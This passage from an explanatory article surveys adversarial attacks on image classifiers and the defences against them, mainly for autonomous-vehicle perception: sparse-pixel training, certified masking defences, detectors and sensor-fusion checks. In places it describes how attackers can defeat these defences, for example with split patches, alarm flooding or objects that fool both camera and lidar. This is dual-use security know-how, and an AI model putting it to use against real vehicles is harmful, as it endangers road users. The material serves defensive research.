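| Against L1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| TRADES with PGD0 | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
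| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The third row is a reason to read the last two with caution. Testing that model only with PGD0, the attack used to train it, would have given a robust accuracy of 61.1%, when the true figure was at most 4.5%. The models trained on Sparse-PGD have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the later tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sTRADES kept at least 80% accuracy under Sparse-PGD but only 58.0% under GRS, and 56.3% when an image counted as a failure if any attack broke it. The corresponding figures for sAT were about 75%, 34.8% and 31.9%.

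A model can lower its training loss by becoming less sensitive to changed pixels, or by developing gradients that lead the training attack to the wrong pixels, which is called gradient masking. Either makes the model appear robust when tested with Sparse-PGD. Gradient masking doesn't affect Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, but Sparse-RS can't replace Sparse-PGD in training because 20 random swaps rarely produce a strong attack. sTRADES is still a real improvement, since its 56.3% accuracy under attack is more than three times what the best L1-trained model kept under a weaker set of attacks.

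The method also works on traffic signs. Zhong and Liu enlarged the images of the German dataset GTSRB to 224 × 224 pixels and let the attacker change 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. An undefended classifier fell from 99.9% accuracy to 0.3%, and one trained with sAT fell from 99.8% to 85.4%. The 85.4% may be too high, because GRS came later and was not part of the test.

Training on scattered pixels protects a model against patches less than training on patches does. Under attack from one 5 × 5 patch, the CIFAR-10 model trained on scattered pixels kept 26.7% accuracy, while a model trained on patches of that size kept 55.9%. Neither model's accuracy is guaranteed to hold against a better attack.

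### Why covering the patch allows a proof

A certified defence comes with a guarantee. For a single patch, the guarantee relies on the attacked image differing from the clean one only inside the patch. If the defender blanks out a region that contains the whole patch, the two images become identical, so the model returns the same label for both, whatever the attacker printed. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is and has to try masks all over the image. Most of these masks leave part of the patch visible, and the attacker may control the model's output in each of those cases.

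*PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, solves this with two rounds of masking. For example, a picture of a stop sign might be a single row of six pixels, and the attacker's patch two pixels wide. Five masks, each two pixels wide, cover every possible position of the patch. In this example, the model returns "stop" on the clean picture under every mask and every pair of masks. The attacker then puts a patch on pixels 2 and 3. The table shows the model's first-round outputs for a strong patch and a weak one.

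| Mask over pixels | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong patch | speed limit | stop | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
| Weak patch | stop | stop | stop | stop | speed limit |

If all five outputs agreed, the defence would return that label. Here they disagree, so for each mask whose output differs from the majority, the defence adds every mask in the set as a second mask.

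With the strong patch, the exception is the mask over pixels 2–3. It has already removed the patch, so the model returns "stop" whichever second mask is added. Because that answer is consistent, the defence returns it. With the weak patch, the exception is the mask over pixels 5–6. Adding the mask over pixels 2–3 removes the patch and changes the output from "speed limit" to "stop". The defence discards the inconsistent answer and returns the majority label, "stop".

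The general proof excludes each way of returning a wrong label:

1. The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the patch and gives the right one.
2. A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label.
3. The defence cannot fall back on a wrong majority, because the mask that covers the patch would then be in the minority, and its answer would pass the second round.

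The proof holds only if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues check this condition on labelled test images and report the share that meet it as the certified accuracy. No attack within the defence's assumptions can push accuracy on the test set below that share, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Certified accuracy estimates how often the defence will protect similar images, but a new camera image can't be certified this way because the check requires its true label.

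### What the guarantee costs

Trying every position in a real image would take too long, so PatchCleanser moves larger masks in larger steps. Each mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the step, minus one pixel, so that a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next. For a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, moved in steps of 33 pixels, are enough. Each mask hides 8% of the image.

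With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one such patch covering 2% of the image. The undefended model had 84.8% clean accuracy, so the defence lowered it by less than one percentage point. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image in this configuration, and a car at 35 mph travels about 10 metres in that time. With fewer and larger masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defence to only some frames of a video, or spreading the masked images over several processors.

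The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size, but a patch takes up more pixels as the camera approaches it. The half-metre poster from the earlier camera example exceeds 32 × 32 pixels when the camera is closer than about 3 metres. At that range, no mask is sure to cover the poster, so the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming a larger patch lowers the certified accuracy, to 46.1% at 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112 × 112.

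The patch's shape also matters. An attacker who can use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image could choose a long strip that extends beyond a square mask. Xiang and colleagues found that six mask shapes together cover all such rectangles. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a 1% square and 49.8% against any 1% rectangle.

### Two or more patches

To remove two patches, the defender may need two masks at once, so the first round has to try every pair. The proof then requires the model to be right under any four masks, two for each round. In general, *K* patches require combinations of up to *K* masks to cover them and up to 2*K* masks to certify an image. With 36 masks, the numbers grow as follows:

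| Patches | Combinations that must include one covering every patch | Combinations to check for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |

Apart from the computing time, defending against two 1% patches is difficult because the model has to be right wherever four masks fall, and together the masks can hide about a quarter of the picture. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against a single 2% square. The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases, so most of the loss comes from the defender not knowing how they are grouped.

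### The strongest certificates of 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figures on ImageNet, with 75.5% certified accuracy against one patch covering 2% of the image and 84.5% clean accuracy. The best earlier result it lists for a vision transformer is 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean. CertMask uses one round of masking, with masks arranged so that a fixed number of them, *c*, cover any possible patch. If the outputs disagree and some label appears exactly *c* times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

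The theorems in the paper prove that enough masks cover the patch, but they don't prove that this vote returns the right label. Suppose two of ten masks cover the patch, so *c* is 2. The attacker's pattern produces "speed limit" under seven of the other eight masks and leaves "stop" under the last, so "speed limit" has seven votes and "stop" has three. Neither label has exactly two votes, so the defence returns "speed limit", although the model was right under both masks that covered the patch. Until a proof rules out patterns like this one, 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, and 64.9% is the safer figure for the state of the art.

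A different advance concerns images that may already contain a patch when the defence first sees them. Without the true label, a defender can only check whether masks change the model's own output. That check can never certify an image on which a patch has fooled the model, because the mask that covers the patch brings back the right label and so changes the output. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, avoid this by using more masks when the image looks attacked:

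1. If no pair of masks changes the model's output, return that output.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose output stays the same under any two further masks. If there is one, treat the image as having one patch and return that output.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks with the same property, treat the image as having two patches, and return the output for that pair.
4. If this fails too, return the original output.

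MRCert issues a certificate when the answer from step 1 or step 2 stays the same after one more mask is added. This check uses three masks in total for step 1, and three in addition to the first mask for step 2. If the model labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, every version of that image with one patch will get the right label and a certificate. PatchCleanser needs the same condition for two patches.

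The table compares MRCert with two other defences on clean ImageNet images. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply double masking to a network's internal features as well as to the image, and VOT votes over many partial views. The last column gives the share of images for which every version with one patch added will receive a certificate.

| Defence | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even when patched |
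|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 × 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| VOT | 16 × 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 16 × 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| VOT | 32 × 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 32 × 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real 16 × 16 patches. MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images on which the patch fooled the undefended model. PatchCURE certified none of them, although it classified more of the 500 correctly (67.6% compared with 62.4%). A vehicle could use a certificate to decide when to trust its camera, but at these rates it would not have one most of the time. Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

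These results are all for patches that cover 0.5% or 2% of the image. Neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify a single 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each covering less than 5% of the image. Most of the proofs also concern classifiers that give one label to a whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that return several labels. This task is closer to interpreting a street scene, but it still doesn't include locating the objects.

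### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

A defence that only has to detect an attack needs a weaker condition. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under each mask applied on its own, any patch that fools it can be detected, because the mask that covers the patch changes the output back to the right label. The defence raises an alarm whenever a mask changes the output. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, an earlier defence of this type, Minority Reports, reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. But an attacker can make such a system raise the alarm on every frame, which is a successful attack on a vehicle that has no driver to take over.

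A certificate also doesn't protect uncertified images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests certified detectors against an actual patch attack, apparently for the first time. In one comparison, the paper's detector withstood 94% of the attacks, while an older group of detectors withstood 67.2%.

### Patches in several pieces

All the single-patch proofs assume that one mask can cover everything the attacker changed. *DorPatch* (2024) describes an attack that violates this assumption by spreading the pattern over several separate pieces. The attack also hides random parts of the image while optimising the pattern, so that the rest still fool the model when a mask covers some of the pieces.

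If an attacker changes pixels 1 and 6 in the six-pixel picture, each of the five masks leaves at least one of them visible. If either pixel alone is enough to produce "speed limit", all five outputs agree on that label and PatchCleanser returns it after the first round. A check that relied on agreement between masked images would even certify the wrong label. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that one mask covers every changed pixel. Lyu and colleagues state the same limit for CertMask, which covers several patches only if they are close together.

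Adding masks is impractical against an attack split into many patches. Covering fourteen 4 × 4 patches, the layout discussed for PGDTrim, could take 14 of the 36 masks, and there are 3.8 billion ways to choose those 14. A certificate would require the model to be right with 28 of the 36 masks in place, which could hide more than three quarters of the picture.

### Certificates for scattered pixels

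An attack on scattered pixels is the extreme case of an attack split into pieces. Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2020) introduced a way to certify robustness against such attacks by deleting pixels at random. The defence makes many copies of an image, keeps *r* random pixels in each, deletes the rest, and returns the label that the model gives most often.

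A changed pixel can affect a copy only if the copy keeps it. If the attacker changes *k* of the image's *N* pixels, the share of copies that contain none of them is

C(*N* − *k*, *r*) / C(*N*, *r*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Call the remaining share Δ. If the right label wins a share *p* of the votes on the clean image, it wins at least *p* − Δ under attack, so it keeps its majority as long as *p* is greater than ½ + Δ. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, Δ has to be below ½.

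This limits how much of the image the model can use. If an attacker changes 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, *r*, the number of pixels kept, can be at most 34 of the 1,024. Keeping 20 pixels gives Δ = 0.33, so the model has to recognise the object in 83% of copies, each showing about 2% of the image.

Random deletion assumes less than PatchCleanser about which pixels the attacker can change, so it must hide much more of the image. A 32 × 32 patch changes 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image. If those pixels could lie anywhere, random deletion could keep no more than 33 of the image's pixels. PatchCleanser assumes they form one square, so it can leave at least 83% of the image visible under any pair of masks. Random deletion also relies on a sample of copies, so its certificates hold with a stated level of confidence, while PatchCleanser's proofs are exact.

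*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia and colleagues, 2022) tightens the calculation and extends it to guarantee that the correct label stays among the model's top few predictions. A model's true robust accuracy lies between the lower limit given by certificates of this kind and the upper limit given by attacks such as GRS.

### Testing a batch of images

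Detection can also work on a group of images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a stored set of clean images, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It compares how widely the features spread in the two sets. It also adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features respond, since attacked images often lie close to a boundary between labels and react less stably.

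USAD combines the two measures into one number, giving less weight to what they have in common. To set the alarm threshold, it mixes the clean and recent images, splits them at random many times, and computes the same number for each split. It raises an alarm if the original number is higher than 95% of those from the random splits, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

The main experiments used PGD to add faint noise across whole CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. The adaptive attacker knows the detection test and adjusts the noise to lower the test's result while still fooling the classifier. The table gives the share of fully attacked batches that each test detected.

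| Test | 10 images, ordinary attack | 10 images, adaptive attack | 50 images, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features only | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD, both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Measuring the spread alone appeared perfect only when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Combining both signals worked much better against an attacker who did, because it is harder to reduce both and still fool the model. Clean images in the batch weaken the test. In a batch of 50, USAD detected the ordinary attack 90.0% of the time when 20 images were attacked, but only 35.0% when 10 were.

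An alarm doesn't identify which image was attacked or give its correct label. The test detects any difference from the clean set, so fog or an unfamiliar town could also trigger it. At 20 frames per second, a vehicle would collect ten images in half a second, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. The 5% limit on false alarms assumes that clean recent images are interchangeable with the stored ones, and consecutive video frames violate that assumption.

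### Agreement across frames and between sensors

Trackers already check detections across frames. These checks stopped the original stop-sign attacks in the main simulations by Wang and colleagues, but often failed against the redesigned ones. Frame checks therefore make attacks harder, but tests that use attacks designed for single images overstate how much the checks help. Some commercial cars keep detected signs in memory, which makes hiding a sign harder but could preserve a false one.

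Man, Muller and colleagues presented another check, PercepGuard, in 2023. It compares an object's label with its movement and raises an alarm when, for example, something labelled a person moves like a car. The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the check and tried to make the object's track fit the false label. Adding information such as the vehicle's own speed to the check made this much harder. PercepGuard detects only wrong labels, so it cannot catch an attack that stops the detector from reporting an object at all.

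A second sensor helps if the attack doesn't affect both sensors. A printed pattern can hide a pedestrian from a camera-based detector without changing the body shape that a lidar measures. The lidar can't read the number on a speed limit sign, though a stored map might supply it. The vehicle also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, a pattern that creates a false obstacle for the stereo camera can stop it. If it brakes only when both report one, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by fooling just one sensor.

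Attackers can also target both sensors. The light-bending film from the Munich study works on cameras and lidars, and a film with the same angle on each could make both give the same wrong position. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shape of a 3D-printed object against camera and lidar models together, and driving software that combined the two sensors failed to detect it. Such an object is harder to make and place than a printed sheet.
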